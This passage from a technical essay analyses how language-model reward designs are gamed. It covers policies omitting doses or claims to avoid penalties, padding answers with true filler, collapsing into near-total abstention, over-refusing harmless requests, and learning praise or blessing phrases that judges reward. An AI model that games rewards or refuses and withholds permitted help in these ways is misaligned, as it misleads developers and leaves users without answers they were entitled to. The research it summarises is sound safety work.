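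The researchers compared three runs. With no factuality penalty, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A constant penalty reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the score. The run with both remedies lowered the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the score near 0.665. The researchers attribute the lower score under the constant penalty to conservatism, which is plausible, but they don't report answer lengths or claim counts for these runs. The third run also added both remedies at once, so the gate's share of the improvement is unknown.

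The policy can influence whether the gate applies the penalty. Suppose 20% of an answer's claims are unsupported. With a rubric score of 0.80, its reward is $0.80 - 0.076 \times 0.20$, or about 0.785. With a rubric score of 0.90, its reward is $0.90 - 0.924 \times 0.20$, or about 0.715. The more complete answer gets the lower reward, so a policy could gain by leaving out useful content to keep the penalty small.

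Since the gate's steepest slope is 12.5, this can happen only when the unsupported share exceeds 8%. In the final evaluation, about 8% of claims from the model trained without the factuality reward were refuted or couldn't be confirmed, compared with 4.5% from the finished model. The perverse incentive would therefore mostly affect answers with a larger unsupported share than usual. The incentive follows from the formula, and *Baichuan-M3* reports no experiment that tests for it.

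### True claims that don't answer the question

Rewarding a model for making more claims can produce padding, as the immigration-law answer illustrates. Amatya, Setty and colleagues examined this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026) while trying to reproduce five training methods, including the one from Chen and colleagues. They call true claims that don't address the prompt *filler claims*.

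When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality term, close to the maximum. The researchers had left the relevance term out of an earlier version of the run. It was worth at most 0.1, and adding it made no measurable difference.

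Filler raises the score most when the model knows little about the subject. An answer with three true claims out of ten scores $3/11$, or 0.27. Adding ten safe statements about the person's profession raises the score to $13/21$, or 0.62. A relevance bonus of 0.1 is too small to offset that gain of 0.35. Across the biographies the researchers collected, the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

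The detail term could not have caused this filler, because its weight in these runs was zero. Any pressure to add claims came from $F/(T+1)$. It is also unclear whether training increased filler. The run covered only 11% of the published number of steps, and 36% of its biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The automatic labels probably overstate the amount of filler, since two human annotators confirmed only 55% of the claims that the relevance filter had marked as irrelevant. The study does show that filler raises the reward. Better evidence that a detail term encourages filler comes from Chen and colleagues' own experiments, in which adding that term to precision raised the claim count and lowered the win rate.

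Another of the five methods, FAITH, instead shortened the average biography from 274 words to 3, with 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of all the models on biographies. The researchers attribute the brevity mainly to the short answers in its fine-tuning data rather than to its reward. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 0.101 when the researchers scored answers with no claims as zero, and 0.781 when they left those answers out of the average. A rubric author faces the same choice when a rule doesn't apply.

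### Claims that need a citation

A rule that requires citations is closer to the dosage rule, because the model can satisfy it by adding something to the answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports that cite them. One part of the reward scores each claim separately.

If a claim has a citation, a judge rates how well the cited passages support it, giving $r=1$ for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The judge also sets $p=1$ if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. If a claim has no citation, the judge sets $p=1$, and sets $r=1$ if the claim doesn't need a citation or $r=0$ if it does. The claim's score is $2rp/(r+p)$, or 0 if $r$ and $p$ are both 0.

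| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Cited, with full support | 1 |
| Cited, with partial support from relevant passages | 0.67 |
| Cited, with no support | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs no citation | 1 |
| Uncited, but needs a citation | 0 |

The citation reward is 0.6 times the average score, plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a passage the model retrieved. An answer with no citations gets zero for the second part.

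An uncited claim that needs no source therefore gets full credit, which is a vacuous pass for a single claim. An answer with two fully supported claims, one partly supported claim and one uncited claim that needs a source averages 0.67. Finding a source that fully supports the fourth claim would raise the average to 0.92, only slightly more than the 0.89 from deleting the claim. Keeping the claim uncited and adding four pieces of common knowledge would raise the average to 0.83. If an attempt to cite the fourth claim would earn that claim less than 0.89 on average, the policy would score higher by dropping it.

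The second part of the reward discourages a model from avoiding citations entirely. An answer with only claims that need no citation can earn at most 0.6, but one valid, well-supported citation makes the full 1.0 possible. After that first citation, this part of the reward gives the model no incentive to include more claims that need sources.

Any incentive to include more content has to come from elsewhere, and DR Tulu's main reward is a rubric that can require specific facts. During training, another model compares the policy's answers and proposes new criteria for the rubric. Shao and colleagues give the example of a negative criterion that could penalize a policy for copying retrieved text word for word to improve its citation scores. They used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they split one run into versions with and without it, the two performed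 comparably. This gives no sign that the citation reward did harm, but similar benchmark scores don't rule out that the policy dropped some claims it couldn't source.

### When declining to answer pays

A policy can also avoid every claim at once by saying that it doesn't know. Many developers reward this deliberately, for good reason, since a model that doesn't know an answer should admit it. (Refusals on safety grounds are a separate matter.) The threshold for answering follows from three numbers. Let a correct answer earn $a$, a wrong one $b$ and declining $d$. If the policy's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering pays when

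$$pa + (1-p)b > d, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{d-b}{a-b}$$

Training schemes set very different thresholds, sometimes without stating them. Amatya and colleagues also tried to reproduce KnowRL. A Llama model trained with KARL came to abstain on more than half of one set of questions.

| Scheme | Correct | Wrong | Declining | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (short questions) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
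| KARL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

The threshold doesn't determine what a policy will learn. Amatya and colleagues trained KnowRL five times with this scoring. In four runs, the model ended up declining 97–100% of the time. The fifth run kept the preliminary fine-tuning stage and the lower learning rate that the original paper specifies, and its model declined about 0.2% of the time.

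When an accuracy measure excludes questions the model declines, it can rise even as the model gives fewer correct answers. On this measure, KnowRL's published model had a reported accuracy of 4.56% on a set of difficult factual questions, up from 1.92% before training. Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise on 500 questions, from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the share of questions the model declined had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

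*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of rewards for declining to answer. A 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia to answer questions that require several steps. It earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $d$ for declining, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right was above $d$. With $d=0.05$, that threshold was only 1 in 20. Yet trained without preliminary fine-tuning, the model declined 99.9% of the time and answered nothing correctly. With $d=0$, the same training produced 49.3% correct answers.

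GRPO's normalization is a likely explanation. Early in training, many groups may contain only wrong answers and refusals, and a lone refusal among wrong answers gets the same large advantage whether $d$ is 0.05 or 0.8. The model could then learn to refuse most questions before it learned to search well enough to benefit from answering.

The collapse didn't happen when Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 worked examples of searching. They then compared fixed rewards for declining with an adaptive one. These are some of their results, averaged over three benchmarks:

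| Reward for declining | Correct, of all questions | Declined | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Adaptive | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

The adaptive version first estimates how often a model that never declines gets each training question right. If that success rate is $p$, declining earns a base reward of $1-p^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma=0.2$ in the best run. Declining earns about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time, and about 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. If the estimates are accurate, answering earns more than declining on average when the success rate is above roughly 25%. The reward for declining also drops when the model declines more often across a batch of questions than the estimates predict, and it approaches −1 in the extreme case.

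The adaptive reward for declining reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions, with no such reward, to 28%, while correct answers fell by only 2.3 percentage points. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same share of wrong answers as the adaptive reward, but correct answers fell by 6.4 points. Most of the answers withheld under the adaptive reward would therefore have been wrong, which is what a developer wants from a reward that permits omission.

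### How much of this applies to dosages

These experiments make trigger avoidance under the dosage rule more plausible, because they show policies leaving out claims, including true ones, when every claim risks a lower score. But their results can't be used to estimate the likely size of the effect under the dosage rule, which requires added warnings rather than correct claims.

A policy can meet the dosage rule by writing better warnings, and it may learn to do so quickly, but writing more can't make a claim true if the policy doesn't know the fact. When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B on trivia questions, false answers dropped sharply within the first 40 steps as the model learned caution, while correct answers began to rise steadily only afterward. This delay could be much shorter with warnings, giving the policy a better chance to learn to write them before doses become rare.

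However, warnings add length even when the policy always gets them right, whereas making a claim true needn't make it longer. A policy that never failed the dosage rule could still gain by leaving out the dose, an incentive with no direct counterpart in a reward for factual precision. Leaving out a correct dose that the reader asked for also does more harm than leaving out a false claim. Removing false claims helps the reader, so some of the brevity in these experiments was an improvement.

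A developer might use both kinds of reward at once. General warnings are usually true, so adding them would tend to raise a factuality reward, as adding filler does. Under Chen and colleagues' first term, adding four true warnings to an answer in which sixteen of twenty claims are true raises the score from 0.76 to 0.80. That could offset part or all of the length penalty.

The dose is also a risky factual claim. *Baichuan-M3* notes that errors in details such as precise drug doses can escape notice, and warns that its system for reusing earlier fact-checks may treat claims with slightly different doses as the same. If 90% of the other claims in an answer are true and the policy has a 70% chance of getting the dose right, a reward for plain precision favors leaving the dose out even without the warnings rule. If doses disappeared in a run that used both the factuality reward and the warnings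 rule, a developer would need a matching run without the warnings rule to find out which one was responsible.

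## Refusal as a way to avoid rules about answers

A refusal avoids rules about an answer's content by leaving out everything that would trigger them. An answer that says only "I can't help with that" contains no dosage, claim or citation, so no rule about those things applies to it. Developers want models to refuse some requests, such as one for help building a bomb, but it is a problem when refusing also scores well on requests that deserve an answer.

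### Evasive models in 2022

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem early. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training an assistant on people's choices between pairs of answers. Some crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. A *preference model* learned from these choices to score new answers, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to give answers that scored higher.

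Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers thought that replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score. To do this, a policy only had to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The crowdworkers had also picked the worse answer in each pair, so the model could learn from their choices what to avoid, but almost nothing about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

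Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. This gave the policy more prompts on which refusing loses credit, but refusing a sensitive question still earned the same score as before.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to change that score. They attributed the evasiveness to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. They replaced the human judgments of harm with a list of written principles. First, a model used the principles to criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. Then a model used the principles to choose the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers trained a new preference model for reinforcement learning partly on these choices.

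The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and it usually explained its objections instead of giving a canned refusal. But with too much training, it became harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. That resembles over-triggering, though no conditional rule was involved.

The study also shows that harmlessness ratings depend on the instructions to raters. When crowdworkers compared the finished models, the researchers asked them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Under that instruction, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the older human data fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which its own preference model probably still rewarded.

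### Letting the request decide whether to refuse

In 2024, OpenAI researchers published a method that settles in advance whether the model should refuse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Separately, a written policy sorts requests into categories and gives each category one of three response types:

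- **Hard refusal**, for requests such as criminal advice. The ideal answer is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply.
- **Soft refusal**, for users who talk about harming themselves. The ideal answer acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but declines to describe methods.
- **Comply**, for acceptable requests, including ones that merely look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

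Rules then rank the possible answers for each type. In simplified form, two of the rankings are:

| Rank | Request calls for a hard refusal | Request calls for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Complies and is fully helpful |
| Less good | Refuses and judges the user | Complies but is less helpful |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Doesn't comply |

The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

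$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is a probability derived from the grader's verdicts, and $w_i$ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers with a known ranking for each of about 6,700 prompts. They adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer outscored each worse one by at least 1.

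A refusal of an acceptable request is therefore at the bottom of the right-hand column. The policy can't move to the other column, because the request alone determines which one applies, but a request can be sorted into the wrong column. Human labels disagreed with the automatic ones on about 10% of the prompts that the automatic system had marked for a hard refusal. On some of these, the reward may have taught the model to refuse a request that a person would have answered.

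### Rules about how to refuse

Some of the rules still depend on how the model answers. "Refusals should not be judgmental" applies only if the model refuses. On its own, this rule would let a model avoid it by explaining how to build the bomb. The ranking prevents this by putting compliance last for such requests.

The policy could also neither refuse nor comply, for example by changing the subject to pizza. A separate proposition about illogical continuations covers that case.

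A third way is to refuse in as few words as possible, because a one-line refusal leaves little room for judgmental language. The rules encourage this, since the ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement of inability. When asked how to create a bomb, the finished model apologized and said it couldn't help with that request. A model trained only for helpfulness also refused, but it added that it didn't want to provide such information and offered to help with something safer, which the researchers labelled a bad, judgmental refusal. OpenAI's rules rank highest a terse reply close to the canned one that Anthropic had been trying to eliminate.

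### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared their method with two baselines, one that used only helpfulness data and one that added safety comparisons from human annotators. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages before it.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered | F1 |
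|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with rule-based rewards refused 3% of acceptable requests, compared with about 15% for the model trained on human safety data. For example, the model trained on human safety data declined to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

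The lead over the helpfulness-only model is less secure, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap is much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where an automatic check found no unsafe content in 96.0% of answers from the model trained with rule-based rewards and 69.3% from the helpfulness-only model. Human safety data did best, at 99.8%, so a developer who cares more about unsafe content than about needless refusals might still prefer human data.

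An earlier run on the human data shows more directly what happens when refusing carries no penalty. The model refused every acceptable request in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The researchers traced this to the comparisons used to train its reward model. Only a third of the acceptable requests came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of its training data. In the payoff formula for the dosage rule, this corresponds to a $v$ near zero. The researchers then added low-ranked refusals for all the acceptable requests, which produced the human-data model in the table.

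### Grading the answer for safety and helpfulness

Deciding whether to refuse based on the request alone works badly when the same words could come from a professional or an attacker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to refuse by judging requests, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a request for the same information that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

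OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5, with a different method. Examples first taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and $h$ measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. The score $h$ is high if the answer does well on *either* kind.

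A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets a reward close to zero. It also has no advantage over a failed attempt, because the reward can't fall below zero. But under the dosage rule, a failed attempt could lose 12 points.

But a refusal with good alternatives can earn a lot. If a full answer has helpfulness $h_F$ and an average safety score of $\bar{s}$, and an entirely safe alternative has helpfulness $h_A$, the full answer pays only when

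$$\bar{s} > \frac{h_A}{h_F}$$

Suppose the full answer would score 1 for helpfulness, and an alternative that withholds the content and suggests something else would score 0.7. On a routine question about ibuprofen, an answer that gives the dose might average 0.98 for safety, so the full answer scores much higher overall. On a question that sounds more suspicious, the full answer might average 0.6 for safety, and the policy does better with the alternative. If the grader gave well-written alternatives 0.95 for helpfulness, the policy would withhold the content whenever the full answer averaged less than 0.95 for safety.

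The product therefore removes the incentive to refuse outright but keeps an incentive to give partial or substitute answers. Yuan and colleagues intend this for dangerous requests, and say that the model will turn to indirect help when a direct answer would lower the safety score too much. The same incentive applies when the safety grader mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one.

For example, GPT-5 withheld all the figures in its reply to the pyrotechnics question, recommended the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. OpenAI's policy rules out those figures, so the omission was deliberate here, but an answer about ibuprofen with the same structure would be useless.

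### Measured effects of safe completions

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale on malicious ones.

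Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on prompts about illicit behavior. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model.

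The gain on benign prompts is evidence that the method didn't teach the model to broadly withhold harmless content. But an answer can score 3 out of 4 on the helpfulness scale either by partly addressing the question or by offering helpful alternatives instead, so the average score can't show how often the model left out the one thing the user wanted.

### Do models give vague answers instead?

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later tested for this in *OpenSafeIntent* by keeping the task fixed and varying the user's apparent purpose. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, and gave them to 20 models. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. If models were withholding useful content whenever a request looked doubtful, the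 drop should be larger.

The drop in helpfulness may be somewhat larger. When the researchers compared their automatic grader with human ratings of one model's answers, the grader scored helpfulness 0.61 points too low on benign prompts and 0.44 too low on dual-use ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. If its errors are the same for the other models, correcting for them would put the drop at about 0.10.

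Some models seem to leave out content they could safely give. Uppaal and colleagues reworded each dual-use prompt several times and compared the safe answers. The gap between the most and least helpful safe answers averaged 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only the wording changed, so the less helpful answers probably omitted something harmless, though noise in the grading could explain part of the gap.

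Vague answers weren't reliably safe either. Outright refusals to dual-use prompts were very rare. High-level answers that stayed on the risky topic made up 22% of responses, and the grader judged 58% of them unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. It judged only 19% unsafe when the model substituted a safer task and answered that concretely. A policy that learns to be vague may therefore become less helpful without becoming much safer. A policy that learns to substitute a safer task does well on safety even when the user needed the original one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their wording, calls such a substitute an *executed alternative*.

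### When graders don't notice what is missing

A reward can discourage withholding only if the grader detects that something was withheld. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores medical answers separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to taper the drug. Claude Opus gave no schedule in any of five answers, but warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times. It also said in those answers that ten days is too short for a safe taper, so withholding the schedule from the patient was arguably defensible.

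All five models with usable results withheld more from patients than from doctors. The average difference in omission harm, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.38 when scored by a Claude model and 0.22 when scored by a second judge. The second judge found almost no difference for Claude Opus. The patient and doctor versions of the scenarios also differed in wording and clinical detail, and Gringras wrote the scenarios to create tension between caution and helpfulness.

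More important for reward design, the second judge found no omission harm in 477 (87%) of the 551 answers that the first evaluation had marked for a harmful omission. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras attributes the missed harms to the rubric, which allows at most 1 point of omission harm for a refusal that refers the user to practical help. A helpfulness reward that scores referrals generously could miss the same omissions. Gringras suggests that training punishes harmful statements heavily and omissions hardly at all, but Gringras trained no models in the study, so this remains a hypothesis.

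Some graders go further and count an answer as safe only if it omits the content. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tests models on users who say they intend to treat themselves, labels an answer unsafe if it gives a dose for a treatment, even with a warning or referral. This rule may suit a test of whether models resist such users. As a training penalty, it would set $q$, the chance that warnings pass, to zero. A model would then gain from giving the dose only if the credit for it exceeded the whole penalty, and better warnings would make no difference.

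### False refusals without a reward

Refusals of harmless requests don't always come from the reward. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 examples of how to answer harmful requests, with no reinforcement learning. Some versions of the safety examples gave a stock refusal followed by an explanation, while others gave only the explanation. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

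On one set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B complied 39% of the time after training with stock refusals and 71% after training with explanations alone. Explanations that named the specific danger raised this to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% or below in all three versions. Even a harmless stock phrase, "Thank you for asking!", at the start of every explanation reduced compliance with the harmless questions from 71% to 44%. The researchers conclude that repeated phrases lead a model to associate superficial features of a request with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that models learn to refuse when they see innocent wording that happened to appear in harmful training examples.

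A policy may therefore refuse too often before any rubric has scored it, so a developer needs to know the refusal rate at the start of training before blaming a conditional rule. That rate must also include answers that seem helpful but withhold the core information. Kim and Kim instructed their judge not to credit such answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" would have counted many of them as compliance.

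## Medical rubrics that mostly reward adding content

Medical models trained on rubrics usually end up writing more, because most criteria in a typical medical rubric require the answer to contain something. A model can therefore gain far more by adding facts and disclaimers than by leaving them out. This is the best reason to doubt that ordinary rubric training often teaches models to avoid conditional rules by omitting content. It is a weaker reason where judges credit answers for content they don't contain.

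### Higher scores, worse answers

The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts. A strong judge graded the answers against automatically generated rubrics. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

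The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

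The rating scale for factual correctness counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and an answer with five or more gets a 1. A longer answer with the same error rate scores lower, so the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the claims were false. As the trained model met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria it met.

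### What the criteria ask for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric criteria for the 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what they rewarded. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

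| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| *All presence-based* | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No medical errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
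| Avoiding some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| *All absence-based* | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The researchers suggest that the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. The model then learns to add whatever is on the list.

They warn that this part of the study is correlational. Training raised presence-based scores while answers got longer and contained more false claims, but the researchers never varied the balance of the criteria to test whether it caused these changes. They suggest testing this next, for example by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

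The researchers also tested the same trained model on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put 76.1% of the weight on the presence of content and 22.5% on its absence. The overall quality rating fell by only 0.24 there, compared with 1.02 on the first set of prompts. The better balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the model never trained on them. The drop must be smaller for some other reason, such as the prompts, so these results don't show whether training on better-balanced rubrics would preserve quality.

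The 90.2% figure also includes some criteria that an answer can meet without adding anything, such as a style criterion that asks for jargon-free language. The classification has no category for conditional rules, so a classifier would probably count "if the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings" as a presence-based safety disclaimer, even though an answer can satisfy it by leaving the dosages out. Criteria that ask for facts, items or topics hold 70.6% of the weight, which is a safer estimate of how much depends on added content.

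### Why avoidance should be rare here

Suppose one of these rubrics also contained the dosage rule. The usual adult dose of ibuprofen is a specific fact, and criteria for specific facts hold about half the weight, so the rubric might well reward stating it. Warnings would cost almost nothing, because the reward has no length penalty and an answer can run to 2,000 tokens (word fragments). With $c$ near zero, leaving the dose out beats giving it with warnings only when

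$$v < w(1-q)$$

where $v$ is the credit for the dose, $w$ the penalty for inadequate warnings and $q$ the chance that the warnings pass. If the two criteria have equal weight, this can't happen unless the warnings always fail, and even then the two choices only tie. If the warnings rule has four times the weight, it happens only when more than a quarter of the attempted warnings fail.

Trigger avoidance should therefore be rare where the trigger itself earns credit. This conclusion comes from a calculation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't study conditional rules separately. It also depends on each prompt's rubric. A rubric can put 90% of its weight on whether content is present and still have no criterion that rewards stating the dose, in which case $v$ is zero and including it earns no credit. An average over thousands of criteria can't show how often this happens.

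### Boilerplate warnings

Safety disclaimers improved more than any other kind of content in the table, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The safety rating still fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, although one might expect more disclaimers to raise it.

Disclaimers are easy to learn because one sentence fits almost every prompt. For example, one criterion requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, and the policy can meet it whatever the user's problem is. A correct dose, however, depends on the drug. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a policy can satisfy disclaimer criteria by appending boilerplate, although they didn't measure how many of the new disclaimers were boilerplate.

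A loosely worded dosage rule would have the same weakness. If it requires only "warnings", the policy can give the dose and add "talk to your doctor before taking any medicine". This passes nearly every time, so the policy gains little by omitting the dose. But somebody with a stomach ulcer still doesn't learn that ibuprofen can cause bleeding. The rule's author would see a steady trigger rate and a high pass rate, and might conclude that the rule was working.

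Requiring the specific risks of each drug would fix this, but the warnings would be harder to write, so $q$ would fall, at least early in training. A lower $q$ makes omission more attractive, so an author who tightens a rule against boilerplate should check that the credit for the dose is still large enough to favor including it.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Presence-based criteria discourage omission only if judges notice when the content is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that they often don't. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion calls for asking where the patient lives. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no checkup schedule, but the judge marked the location criterion as met.

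Fan and Yoon use the term *vacuous credit* for a high score on a criterion when the answer completely omits what the criterion requires. An answer can get this credit for empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications.

They measured it with a deletion test on 1,000 answers that the judge had marked as correct during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. One removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. The judges then graded both versions.

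| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the required content lowered the share that kept credit by only 11 percentage points more than the control edit did. With GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points. If GPT-5.5 didn't remove all of the relevant content, these results make the judges look worse than they are. Even so, both differences are much smaller than a rubric author would want.

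A different experiment also suggests that leaving content out may lower a reward only slightly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that when rewards add up medical criteria, deleting an answer's key advice lowered its reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra item raised it by 7.3. Either a low weight on the key advice or a lenient judge could produce this result, so the experiment doesn't separately measure vacuous credit.

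### Why omission becomes cheap

Vacuous credit reduces the benefit of including the dose. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge credits the dose criterion when the answer gives the dose, and $f$ the probability that it does so when the answer contains only generic advice. Giving the dose then raises the expected reward by

$$v_{\text{eff}} = v(a - f)$$

instead of by $v$. If the deletion results carried over to doses, $a - f$ would be about 0.11 for the weaker judge and 0.25 for the stronger one. A criterion worth 2 points on paper would then reward the dose with about 0.2 or 0.5 points.

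In the ibuprofen example with $c=1$, $w=5$ and $q=0.9$, adding the dose and its warnings lowers the expected score by 1.5 points before any credit for the dose. A credit of 2 points outweighs that loss if the judge is accurate, but not with either of these judges. To make the dose worth giving, the author would have to raise its credit to about 6 points with the stronger judge and 13.5 with the weaker one.

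These figures only illustrate the size of the problem, because the deletion test covered many kinds of criteria and a judge may find a missing number easier to spot than a missing question about where someone lives. A rubric author could repeat the test on dosage criteria alone by deleting the doses from a few hundred answers and grading them again.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a policy would learn to exploit a similar fault by building it into the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. In separate runs, the model learned to use favored words, blessing phrases and praise for its own answer, but it didn't learn to use a favored format. Its HealthBench score was 47.4 after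 training without a bonus, 44.4 with the bonus for words, 43.2 with the bonus for blessings and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

In these experiments, policies adopted features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers. Generic safety advice probably appears in many good medical answers, so a policy might find that shortcut early. But the experiments didn't test this, and their bonus was more reliable than credit from a judge that makes mistakes only some of the time.

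### How vacuous credit differs from a vacuous pass

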